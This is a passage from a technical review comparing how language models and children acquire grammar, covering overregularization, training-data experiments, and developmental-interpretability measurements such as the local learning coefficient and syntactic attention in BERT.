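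*Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models* (Haga, Sugawara and colleagues, 2024) tracked how small models rated correct and incorrect verb forms during training. The models showed a clear U-shaped curve, but only for some verbs. This is the most relevant positive result because the models learned from text rather than from lists of verb pairs. However, their preferences among kinds of overregularization did not fully match children's.

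Other studies of language models provide little evidence about overregularization. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found U-shaped curves on some BLiMP sets, but these don't show overregularization because BLiMP contrasts real forms such as "broke" and "broken" and doesn't include "breaked". *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) trained models on 26 million words of conversation with children, which would suit the question well, but it reduced "laughed" and "laughing" to "laugh" to study other kinds of overgeneralization, so the training data contained no -ed endings.

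The usual scoring of minimal pairs would also hide errors as rare as children's. A model that gave "went" a probability 39 times that of "goed" would score 100% on the pair. If it sampled between the two in proportion to their probabilities, it would produce "goed" 2.5% of the time, the same as the median child. Researchers could use this share, *p*("goed") / [*p*("goed") + *p*("went")], to compare models with children directly and to check whether the share starts near zero, rises and then falls.

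### A dip in a simple curve-fitting task

Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, removed language altogether to study how a network learns a rule with exceptions. The network receives a number *x* between 0 and 1 and has to output:

*f*(*x*) = sin(2π*x*) + 0.8 if *x* is between 0.55 and 0.70

*f*(*x*) = sin(2π*x*) otherwise

The sine curve represents the -ed rule, and the raised stretch represents irregular verbs. Sabatelli trained a small network for 1,200 passes over 256 examples and repeated this with 20 random seeds. The examples included both the rule and the exceptions from the start.

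To track whether the network had learned the exceptions, Sabatelli subtracted the value given by the rule from the network's output in the middle of the raised stretch. This offset is 0 if the network applies the rule and 0.8 if it has learned the exceptions. It reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 as the network learned the rule, and then rose towards 0.8.

The fall from peak to trough was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples and almost zero when they made up 40%. The size of the fall also depended on the rule. Two other curves produced a similar dip, but a third, 4(*x* − 0.5)³ + 0.5 sin(4π*x*), produced a fall of only 0.005. Sabatelli concludes that a network can learn rare exceptions early, then wrongly apply the rule to them, and later recover them, but leaves open which features of a task cause this.

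The experiment shows that a dip can occur without a change in the training data. The 1986 network's dip depended on such a change, which was its weak point. It is less clear whether the new network had learned the exceptions before it lost them. In the middle of the raised stretch, the sine curve averages about −0.70, so the correct answers average about 0.10. A network that had learned nothing and output 0 everywhere would have an offset of 0.70, higher than the early peak of 0.65.

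The same arithmetic could explain why one curve produced no dip. That curve averages about 0.48 in the raised stretch, so the correct answers there average about 1.28, and a network that output 0 would start well below both the rule and the exceptions. For the three curves that did produce a dip, the correct answers for the exceptions are all close to zero, so a network that output 0 would start out nearly right on them. The apparent early learning may therefore come from where the exceptions lie. Children have no such head start, because they have to learn "went" before they can say it. Lowering the stretch by 0.8 instead of raising it would test this explanation, since an output of 0 would then be far from the exceptions.

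### Which child errors models reproduce

Overregularization alone is weak evidence of human-like learning, because any learner that picks up a dominant pattern may apply it too widely. Kirov and Cotterell also tested a rule-learning program that preferred the regular form for every verb, even irregular ones from its training data. The timing and rate of the errors are a better test, but models either match children poorly on these measures or haven't been compared with them.

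Bare verbs are a second common error. Theakston, Lieven and Tomasello (2003), in *The Role of the Input in the Acquisition of Third Person Singular*, describe a stage in which children say both "it go there" and "it goes there". The early bias towards plural verbs in Evanson and colleagues' models looks similar, because the English plural form is usually the bare verb, but the cause could be different. A model that favours plurals should also prefer "he are" to "he is", whereas leaving off endings would not produce that preference. Testing "Yesterday he walk" against "Yesterday he walked" would also help distinguish the two causes, since "walked" is used with both singular and plural subjects.

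| What children do | What models do |
|---|---|
| Say "goed" for "went" | Networks trained on verb pairs make this kind of error, and some small language models temporarily favour such forms |
| Use irregular forms correctly for a long time before the first error | The 1986 network did after a change in its data, and small language models show a U-shaped curve for some verbs |
| Occasionally say "ated" | The 1986 network did, while Kirov and Cotterell's network did not in a test unlikely to reveal it |
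| Say "he go" | Some models favour plural verbs early in training, which may have a different cause |
| Leave out "the" and "a" | The small Pythia model that La Fiandra and colleagues compared with children never did |

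## Controlled training experiments: what sets the order

Researchers have shown in controlled experiments that changing a model's training text affects how much grammar it learns. Nearly all of these experiments test models only at the end of training, so it is mostly unknown whether the text also affects the order in which models learn grammar.

Four causes could explain why models learn grammatical structures in a shared order. A model may learn a structure early because it is frequent in the text or because it is simple. It may learn a structure late because it has to learn something else first. The model's design and training method may also favour some patterns whatever the text contains, a tendency called an inductive bias.

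Checkpoint studies cannot separate these causes, because in ordinary text the rarer structures also tend to be more complex and to contain simpler ones. Researchers therefore change one property of the text, train a new model from scratch on the altered text, and compare it with a model trained on the original.

### Verb frequency

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, changed how often 60 verbs appeared in the training text of BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They started with 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, removed every sentence containing one of the verbs, and put some of those sentences back. In nine versions of the text, each verb appeared between 1 and 10,000 times in the singular and equally often in the plural.

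The researchers trained a new model on each version of the training data, and the models made fewer agreement errors on a verb with every increase in its frequency. The researchers estimate that BERT needs 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn which form is singular and which is plural. In principle, one example could be enough, since "All of the dogs dax" shows that "dax" is plural.

They then kept one form of each verb at a constant frequency and varied the other. The model made more errors on the constant form when the other form was more common. In a BERT trained on unaltered text, the error rate on nonsense sentences was 2.2% where the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% where the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one. These two figures are observational, so they also include the effect of the correct form's own frequency.

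The plural form of an English verb is also the infinitive and often a noun, so it tends to be more common than the singular. In the text that Wei and colleagues used, for example, "combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats". This imbalance may explain why Evanson and colleagues' models favoured plural verbs early in training.

On nonsense sentences, BERT made agreement errors on 17.6% of subject–verb pairs that never occurred together in training, compared with 15.6% of pairs that did. A model that had only memorised which verbs go with which subjects would have had to guess on the new pairs and would have got half of them wrong. BERT therefore seems to learn a fairly general rule but to apply it unreliably to rare verbs. The point at which a model appears to acquire agreement will depend on which verbs the test contains.

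### Frequent and rare words in the same construction

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, measured how much word frequency affects a model's accuracy on three constructions. They sorted minimal pairs by the average frequency of their content words, counting more than 10,000 occurrences as frequent and fewer than 1,000 as rare. The table shows the accuracy of a small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words from the BabyLM collection.

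| Construction | Frequent words | Rare words | Rare words, with added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 91% | 60% | 76% |
| Questions with words like "what" | 92% | 61% | 70% |
| Relative clauses | 88% | 48% | 65% |

Scores on the three constructions are only 4 points apart when the test uses frequent words, but they fall by 31 to 40 points when it uses rare words. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the model has acquired all three constructions when tested on frequent words and none when tested on rare ones. A test that used frequent words in questions and rare words in relative clauses could produce the human order through vocabulary alone.

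The comparison of frequent and rare words is not itself an experiment, because rare words differ from frequent ones in other ways too. What Liu and Kim changed was the model's memory at the time of the test. They stored contexts from text together with the token that followed each one. For each prediction, the software found the 16 most similar stored contexts and combined their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

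*p*(token) = 0.25 × *p*(token from memory) + 0.75 × *p*(token from model)

Across the three constructions, adding a memory of stored examples raised accuracy on rare words by about 14 points and left accuracy on frequent words almost unchanged. Stored examples helped most when they had the same structure as the test sentence, while those that only had a similar meaning mostly did not help. Even with the memory, accuracy was 14 to 24 points lower on rare words than on frequent ones.

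### Learning a construction without seeing it

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation if a model can learn a construction that never appears in its training text. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in the 100-million-word BabyLM collection, or about one in every 5,000 utterances.

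The test was stricter than an ordinary minimal pair. The model had to prefer the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", to four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model that guessed on each comparison would pass 6.25% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

Models trained on the full text passed the test 70% of the time. When the researchers removed all the examples of the construction they had found, new models still passed 47% of the time. In a third version of the text, they replaced the examples with over 2,000 in an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version passed an equivalent test on the ungrammatical order only 37% of the time, a lower rate than that of the models trained with the real examples removed.

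The search might have missed a few examples, so the researchers also checked whether a few could make such a difference. They replaced 300 of the real phrases with ungrammatical ones, and the results barely changed.

The models must therefore have learned about the construction from other sentences. To find out which ones, Misra and Mahowald removed several related patterns from the text, one at a time, and repeated other sentences to keep the total number of tokens constant. They scored the correct phrases with a measure that discounts the frequency of the individual words:

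score = (1/*n*) log [*p*(phrase, according to the model) / *p*(phrase, from word frequency alone)]

where *n* is the length of the phrase. The table shows what happened when the text also lacked the construction itself.

| What the researchers removed | Utterances affected | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| "The" and similar words before the same sequence, as in "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
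| Plural amounts treated as singular, as in "a few days" or "five miles is a long way" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough sentences to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Unrelated sentences, chosen at random | 571,874 | Smaller than the large drops |

When trained without phrases like "a few days" and "five miles is", the model gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing the most similar-looking phrases, those with "the", made almost no difference. This is good evidence that learning one construction can depend on text that contains another. It doesn't show that the model has to master "a few days" first, because the researchers tested only finished models. The model could get better at both constructions together as it learns that English can treat an amount as a single thing.

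Variety also mattered when the number of examples stayed the same. The researchers split the 2,448 phrases into two halves, one with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns, and one that kept repeating the same ones. Models learned the construction better from the varied half. One structure may therefore be easier to learn than another that is equally frequent in the text.

### Speech to children as training text

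If frequency and variety matter, models trained on speech to children should develop differently from models trained on encyclopaedia articles. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on CHILDES transcripts of adults talking to children, and others on equal amounts of Wikipedia text. The English text came to 4.3 million words, the German 3.8 million and the French 2.3 million.

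| Test | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro, which uses words familiar to children | 76% | 69% |
| English subject–verb agreement | 60% | 71% |
| French subject–verb agreement | 64% | 80% |
| German subject–verb agreement | 69% | 81% |

The models had equal BLiMP averages but differed in what they learned. The tests on which the models trained on speech to children did better include some that involve questions, and about 40% of the English utterances in their training text are questions. With a fixed threshold of 70%, the English Wikipedia models would count as having acquired agreement, but the models trained on speech to children would not.

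Differences in vocabulary could distort these comparisons. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the English transcripts and 5 times in the Wikipedia sample. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new agreement tests using only words that both texts contained, ranging from rare to common. One set was based on word frequencies in the transcripts and another on those in Wikipedia. The Wikipedia models still scored 8 to 21 points higher on every comparison, so unfamiliar words do not explain their advantage.

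The experiment doesn't show which property of Wikipedia is responsible. Its English sentences average 25 words, compared with 6 in the transcripts, and its text is much less repetitive. In *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, Güven, Rogers and van der Goot (2025) suggest another candidate, relative clauses, which by their count make up 11.5% of Simple English Wikipedia and 0.8% of CHILDES. These clauses often put another noun between the subject and its verb, which gives a model practice at matching the verb to its subject rather than to the nearer noun.

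### Verb meaning and agreement during training

Most of these comparisons cover only finished models, but *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* includes tests during training. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on four texts of equal size: speech to children, conversation between adults, Wikipedia, and the written part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. They tested grammatical agreement and verb choice. For instance, a model should prefer "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" to the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit".

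With all four texts, the models learned to choose suitable verbs before they learned agreement, but the text affected how far apart the two skills were. After one pass through the speech to children, the models chose the right verb almost 80% of the time but scored under 60% on agreement. The gap stayed large throughout training on this text. With the two written texts, agreement began to catch up after about three passes.

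This seems to conflict with evidence that models learn grammatical form before meaning, such as the *CxMP* results for OLMo 2, but the verb test may not require much understanding. When the researchers shuffled the words within every training sentence, models trained on the speech to children still chose the right verb about 80% of the time, down from 93%. Knowing that "sit" and "stool" tend to occur together is often enough. The agreement test includes harder sentences, in which a phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Which skill comes first probably depends on how hard each test is, so neither result establishes whether models generally learn form or meaning first.

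### The order of presentation

Adults speak to children in longer and more complex sentences as the children grow older. If that order helps learning, models should benefit from it too. Training on material in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, is called curriculum learning.

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained GPT-2 on 29 million words of CHILDES in three orders. They divided the conversations into five blocks and trained on each block ten times before moving to the next. They did the same with conversations that GPT-4 had written for children of different ages. The table shows accuracy on Zorro.

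| Order of conversations | CHILDES | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest children first | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Oldest children first | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Random | 76.9% | 79.5% |

Presenting the youngest children's conversations first gave no advantage. The largest difference was about two points, which could plausibly be chance with three training runs per condition. Shuffling the utterances within each CHILDES conversation lowered the score from 78.3% to 77.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that this local order matters, but its effect on grammar is small. A mixed BabyLM sample of the same size gave 82.9%, so the choice of text made more difference than its order.

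The result may be weak partly because sorting conversations by age hardly sorts them by grammar. Güven and colleagues wrote some 300 search patterns to classify the sentences in CHILDES as simple, interrogative or complex, following Friedmann and Reznick's three stages. Complex sentences made up 21% of the text for babies under one, 14.6% for one-year-olds and only 23.8% for five-year-olds. Questions were most common at age three, at 17.5%, and simple sentences rose and fell without a clear trend.

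The transcripts pool children who develop at different speeds, and activities such as play and reading aloud. This could hide stages in the speech that each child hears. The patterns also failed to classify 29% of the sentences. Still, children evidently hear complex sentences long before they produce them, so relative clauses probably don't come late in children's speech merely because adults avoid them at first.

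Güven and colleagues also imposed the children's order directly, training GPT-2 on all the simple sentences, then the questions, then the complex sentences. This did not improve the models' grammar. They scored 69.9% on BLiMP, compared with 71.1% for models trained on the same sentences in random order, though they predicted human reading times somewhat better.

Another experiment tested whether knowledge of simple sentences carries over to complex ones. The researchers trained separate models on 2 million tokens of a single sentence type and measured their perplexity on the others. A model trained only on basic subject–verb sentences had a perplexity of 31,537 on relative clauses. A model trained only on relative clauses had a perplexity of 2,348 on subject–verb sentences, lower than the 4,949 of the model trained on them. All these figures are very high, and the subject–verb text consists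 largely of fragments such as "Run!" and "all gone", so the models had learned little. But the result does not support the idea that a model needs simple sentences first.

Results from the wider BabyLM competition are similar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13 of the 31 teams in that year's challenge tried some form of curriculum, ordering text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard it was for a model to predict. Most found no consistent improvement. Bazin and colleagues report that hand-made orders also failed to help consistently in the second challenge, but that methods in the third that set the order based on the model's own progress had substantial effects. An order that suits a model may be very different from the one a child experiences.

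### Repeated passes and "realistic" text

Bazin and colleagues doubt that such experiments reproduce a child's situation closely enough to explain how children learn. Their objection to repeated passes applies most strongly to the model that won the 10-million-word category of the 2023 challenge. It was trained for over 2,000 passes, or 20 billion words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 2,000 years to hear that many. The organisers also called training for hundreds of passes cognitively implausible, and later challenges set a limit of ten.

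The other objection is that nobody has defined realistic training text. About 58% of the second BabyLM collection is transcribed speech, but teams could add their own material, and the winning model's training text was only about 19% speech and 10% speech to children. A winning model in the third challenge used no speech to children at all. Estimates of the share of questions in CHILDES also vary. Padovani and colleagues counted only adult speech and found 40%, whereas Güven and colleagues classified 7.8% of a different selection as questions.

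Bazin and colleagues argue that if models learned as children do, training them on more child-like text should affect their performance. Since it has no consistent effect on benchmark scores, they conclude that models and children learn in different ways. This conclusion is premature because researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to children helps children themselves, and because similar average scores can hide opposite effects on questions and agreement.

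Modellers can also answer the objection about repeated passes. Warstadt and colleagues cite research suggesting that the brain replays some past experiences, although this is far from showing that a child goes over every utterance ten times. A better reply is that both models in a controlled experiment make repeated passes, so repetition cannot explain why Misra and Mahowald's models did worse when trained without phrases like "a few days". Repeating a whole text also leaves the relative frequencies of its structures unchanged.

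This reply works for claims about what a model can learn from a given text. As Bazin and colleagues explain, a model can show that learning is possible without some proposed inborn knowledge, even if it differs from a child in other ways. To support a claim that children learn by the same process, the model must resemble a child much more closely. Repetition is also a greater problem for acquisition orders than for final scores, because by the second pass a model has already been trained on every structure in the text.

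### Causes of accuracy and causes of order

Changing the training text can raise a model's accuracy on every construction without changing the order in which it learns them. It can also make the model learn one construction earlier without affecting any final score. Experiments that test models only after training therefore cannot establish what sets the order, even when they identify a cause of higher accuracy.

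The strongest evidence for an effect on accuracy concerns the frequency of verb forms, which Wei and colleagues varied directly. Misra and Mahowald isolated the contribution of related constructions, though only for one rare phrase type. They also found that models that predict from short word sequences scored 0% on that phrase type after training on the same text, so the learner's biases matter too. Training a model on another language first also changes its English scores. None of these experiments varies structural complexity while holding sentence length and frequency constant.

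No experiment has isolated any of the four causes of the order. The study of verb meaning and agreement found the same order in models trained on four different texts, but those texts differed in many ways at once. Michaelov and colleagues found that three model designs go through the same phases when trained on identical text. This suggests that design has little influence on the broad course of learning, but those phases describe word statistics rather than grammar. Researchers have delayed a gain in grammar by intervening on a model's attention, but this doesn't explain why the gain normally comes when it does. The missing experiment would train a model on text in which relative clauses are as common as questions and record which it acquires first.

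## Measurements inside the model during training

Grammar tests detect a skill only once it affects a model's output, so researchers also take measurements inside models during training, hoping to see a skill while it is still forming. The best evidence that this is possible comes from BERT. During training, some of its components suddenly begin to track the grammatical links between words, and its grammatical accuracy rises soon afterwards. Penalising this tracking lowers its later accuracy. Most other internal measurements change at the same time as a skill or after it.

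### What developmental interpretability proposes

In their founding statement of developmental interpretability, Hoogland and colleagues organise the programme around phase transitions, sudden changes in a model's structure during training. They compare this to developmental biology, which explains an organism by following the main steps of its growth from an embryo. Their working hypothesis is that enough of what a model learns arises in these transitions for researchers to understand the finished model by studying them one at a time.

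They also list ways this could fail. Only a few important structures might form suddenly, or transitions might happen so often that nobody can pick out the ones that matter. A single transition might involve most of the model, making it as hard to interpret as the whole. Or the structures might be too isolated from each other to explain the finished model together.

The statement's practical aims are to detect when structure changes, find which parameters changed, and work out how the change fits with the rest of the model. Ideally, developers could then prevent a dangerous capability from forming or abort the training run. This would require detecting a transition in its early stages, but not predicting it beforehand.

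One reader asked whether the researchers expected to find the conditions for a transition before it happened. Daniel Murfet, a co-author, replied that a model's performance lags behind a transition and that their measure seemed to respond earlier. He did not know whether it responded early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

Kendiukhov (2025) makes a stronger claim in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, arguing that the approach offers a way to predict and monitor how models acquire capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by contrast, assigns forecasting to a separate programme called Interpretability Across Time. The survey adds that nobody has yet shown that the measure Murfet had in mind can predict a transition before it occurs.

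### The local learning coefficient

That measure is the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely a model's parameters can change before its loss rises. The loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, and training lowers it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is lowest at *w* = 0. For any tolerance, the loss stays within that tolerance of its lowest value over some range of *w*. The coefficient depends on how quickly this range narrows as the tolerance decreases.

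| Loss | Shape of the valley | Width at tolerance 0.01 | Width at tolerance 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | ½ |
| 100*w*² | Steep | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | ½ |
| *w*⁴ | Very flat at the bottom | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | ¼ |

The steep valley is ten times narrower than the ordinary one, but the range shrinks at the same rate in both, so they have the same coefficient. The coefficient therefore does not measure steepness in the everyday sense. It is lower for *w*⁴ because the bottom of that valley is flat in a stronger sense, so the range shrinks more slowly.

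With many parameters, the range becomes a volume. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε:

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ

where *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Some valleys need an extra logarithmic factor. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, a parameter that behaves like *w*² adds ½ to λ, one that behaves like *w*⁴ adds ¼, and one that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The coefficient is therefore a rough count of the parameters the model is effectively using, and researchers often read a rise in it as a rise in complexity.

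Nobody can calculate this volume for a real language model, so researchers estimate λ by sampling:

1. Start from the checkpoint's parameters, *w*\*.
2. Repeatedly move the parameters a little, partly towards lower loss and partly at random, with a pull back towards *w*\*.
3. Record the loss at each step and average it.
4. Subtract the loss at *w*\* and multiply by a scaling factor:

λ̂ = *n*β [ average of ℓ(*w*) − ℓ(*w*\*) ]

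Here λ̂ is the estimate, *w* is a sampled set of parameters, ℓ is the loss on the training examples, *n* is the number of examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The sampler is designed to visit each *w* with probability proportional to exp(−*n*βℓ(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²), where ‖*w* − *w*\*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint and γ is the strength of the pull toward it.

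The three valleys show why this works. If *n*β is 50 and the pull is negligible, the average loss in the ordinary valley is 0.01, which gives 50 × 0.01 = ½. In the steep valley, the samples stay closer to the bottom, so the average loss is again 0.01. In the flat valley, it is 0.005, which gives ¼.

The theory defines λ only at a local minimum of the loss, but a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, still estimated λ throughout training and got stable values when the pull was strong enough. With poorly chosen settings, the samples can move to a different, better solution, or the estimate can grow without limit. The method is also slow, taking about 200 hours on one high-end processor to estimate λ at every checkpoint of a language model with only 3 million parameters.

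### Why the coefficient might mark stages

The programme's mathematical basis is singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. It describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible parameter setting against the data. Such a learner favours the region of settings with the lowest free energy, which is approximately:

free energy ≈ *n*ℓ + λ log *n*

The first term penalises poor predictions and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 20, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. With 5,000 examples, choosing the complex solution lowers the first term by 50 but raises the second by 85, so the learner selects the simple one. With 10,000 examples, it lowers the first term by 100 and raises the second by only 92. The learner switches abruptly to the complex solution at about 9,100 examples, and λ jumps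 from 20 to 30.

Ordinary training follows a single path through the possible parameter settings instead of weighing all of them. The founding statement also offers only as a conjecture the claim that most sudden changes in training are transitions of this kind. The formula is a reason to look for stages in λ, but it doesn't show that a language model goes through them.

### Stages in a small language model

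Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for such stages in a two-layer transformer. They placed the boundaries at points where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped changing, then searched for other changes within each stage.

Several of these changes involve attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on other tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. After "A B C A B", it predicts "C". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token.

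| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions came to match the statistics of two-token sequences |
| 900–6,500 | Predictions of common three- and four-token sequences improved, and the model began to use token position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model became better at using earlier context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

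Similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds. The progression from short to longer sequences also fits the phases Michaelov and colleagues found in word statistics. But none of the measurements tested grammar, so the stages do not show when the model learned agreement or relative clauses.

The coefficient fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler as it formed new structure. Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain this. They also call the link between the coefficient and the model's development preliminary, because they did not establish that either causes the other.

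The method identifies stages in hindsight. The researchers smoothed the whole curve and then looked for places where its slope was close to zero. During a training run, a plateau would be hard to tell from the end of learning until the coefficient began to move again. The coefficient can reveal a change even when researchers don't know what to look for, but they then have to work out what changed.

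In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the model's internal state before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen which ones the finished circuit used.

Researchers have since estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, George Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the coefficient followed similar curves in heads with the same function and gradually diverged between heads with different functions. Heads with higher coefficients tended to memorise a greater number of common token sequences, while heads with lower coefficients tended to follow simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets. Measuring individual heads makes it easier to locate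 a change within the model, but the method has so far been used only on very small models.

Research on induction heads also provides causal evidence. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers and, as Kendiukhov reports, found that those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier context at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform the same function as induction heads, one-layer models gained this ability, which they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier.

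### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran a similar test on grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). In "the bird builds ugly nests", "nests" is the object of "builds", and "ugly" describes "nests". Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in one such relation, so one head may link verbs to their objects and another adjectives to their nouns.

To measure this, the researchers found, for each word, the other word that a head connected it to most strongly. They counted the head as correct if that other word was the word's parent in a standard grammatical analysis. For each type of relation they used the head that did best, then calculated the share of correct links across 1,000 newspaper documents.

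They trained BERT with three random seeds and dated sudden changes by finding the step *t* with the largest value of:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where *f* is a score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score is 20, 22 and 40 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value at the middle one is 18 − 2 = 16. The formula finds the point where improvement speeds up most, so it does not require a fixed accuracy threshold.

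In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Average accuracy on BLiMP turned upwards later, while the loss was still falling. By one measure, the complexity of BERT's internal representations declined for most of training but rose between the jump in syntactic attention and the upturn in BLiMP accuracy.

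A very small change in probabilities can make accuracy jump, so Chen and colleagues also measured how much attention went to the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. Both still changed abruptly. The jumps also remained when the researchers measured progress by how far the parameters had moved, so unusually large training steps do not explain them.

Five BERT runs released by other researchers are consistent with this result. They cannot confirm the order in which syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy rose, because both had already risen by the first checkpoint, at 20,000 steps.

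### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

One rise can precede another without causing it, so the researchers intervened during training. They changed what the model was trained to minimise:

new loss = usual loss + *k* × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive *k* penalises syntactic attention and a negative *k* rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Usual loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
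|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

Models trained with the penalty throughout showed no clear jump in either syntactic attention or grammatical accuracy. When the researchers changed when the jump in attention occurred, the jump in accuracy still followed it. This is much stronger evidence than the timing alone, and it makes it plausible that syntactic attention affects when BERT's grammar improves.

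The scores support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. At 100,000 steps, the penalised models still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the normal models. At 300,000 steps, they scored 12 points above chance, compared with 25, although these averages are uncertain by about 5 points. Some of the penalised models' remaining accuracy may come from shortcuts, and the researchers accept that these models eventually learn other ways to represent some of the grammar.

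Rewarding syntactic attention during training left accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, about the same and made the models much worse at predicting text. Across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, syntactic attention did not correlate significantly with BLiMP accuracy. A model may need a certain amount of syntactic attention before its grammar can improve, and benefit little from more. If so, measuring it could help predict when accuracy will rise, but not how high.

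The penalty may also have removed more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together and informative about each other, so discouraging attention between them deprives the model of other useful clues. The penalised models' attention was less concentrated on nearby words. Penalising attention between unlinked words that are just as close would help to separate the effect of losing syntax from the effect of losing these clues.

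The effect also depended on when the penalty was lifted. Penalised models had an early drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to a competing strategy based on more distant words and their meanings. When they lifted the penalty at 3,000 steps, syntactic attention jumped earlier and higher than normal. When they kept it on well past 6,000 steps, syntactic attention never jumped. Lifting it in the middle of the early drop produced the worst models. The small benefit of a brief penalty was no longer significant by 300,000 steps.

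These results concern BLiMP's average accuracy. Accuracy clearly improved at the second jump on most of its test sets, but fell at the first jump on some. The experiment therefore helps explain when grammar improves overall, but does little to explain why BERT would learn one construction before another. BERT also sees the words on both sides of a gap, unlike the models behind chatbots.

### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

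Attention patterns show where a model takes information from, but not what it represents. To study its representations, researchers break down its internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something specific, such as plural nouns. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few features at a time.

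Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint produces a different list of features each time, which makes it hard to match features across checkpoints. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders with 16,384 features to study subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each.

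They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would weaken if they switched a feature off. They then compared the size of this effect across checkpoints:

share at checkpoint *c* = |effect at *c*| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared

For example, effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would give shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. The table shows some of the features that mattered for agreement in Pythia.

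| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The word "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early in training, Pythia relied more on features for particular words and word endings, and later more on features for whole grammatical classes. Measuring these features can help distinguish a shortcut from a rule, because two checkpoints can reach the same score in different ways.

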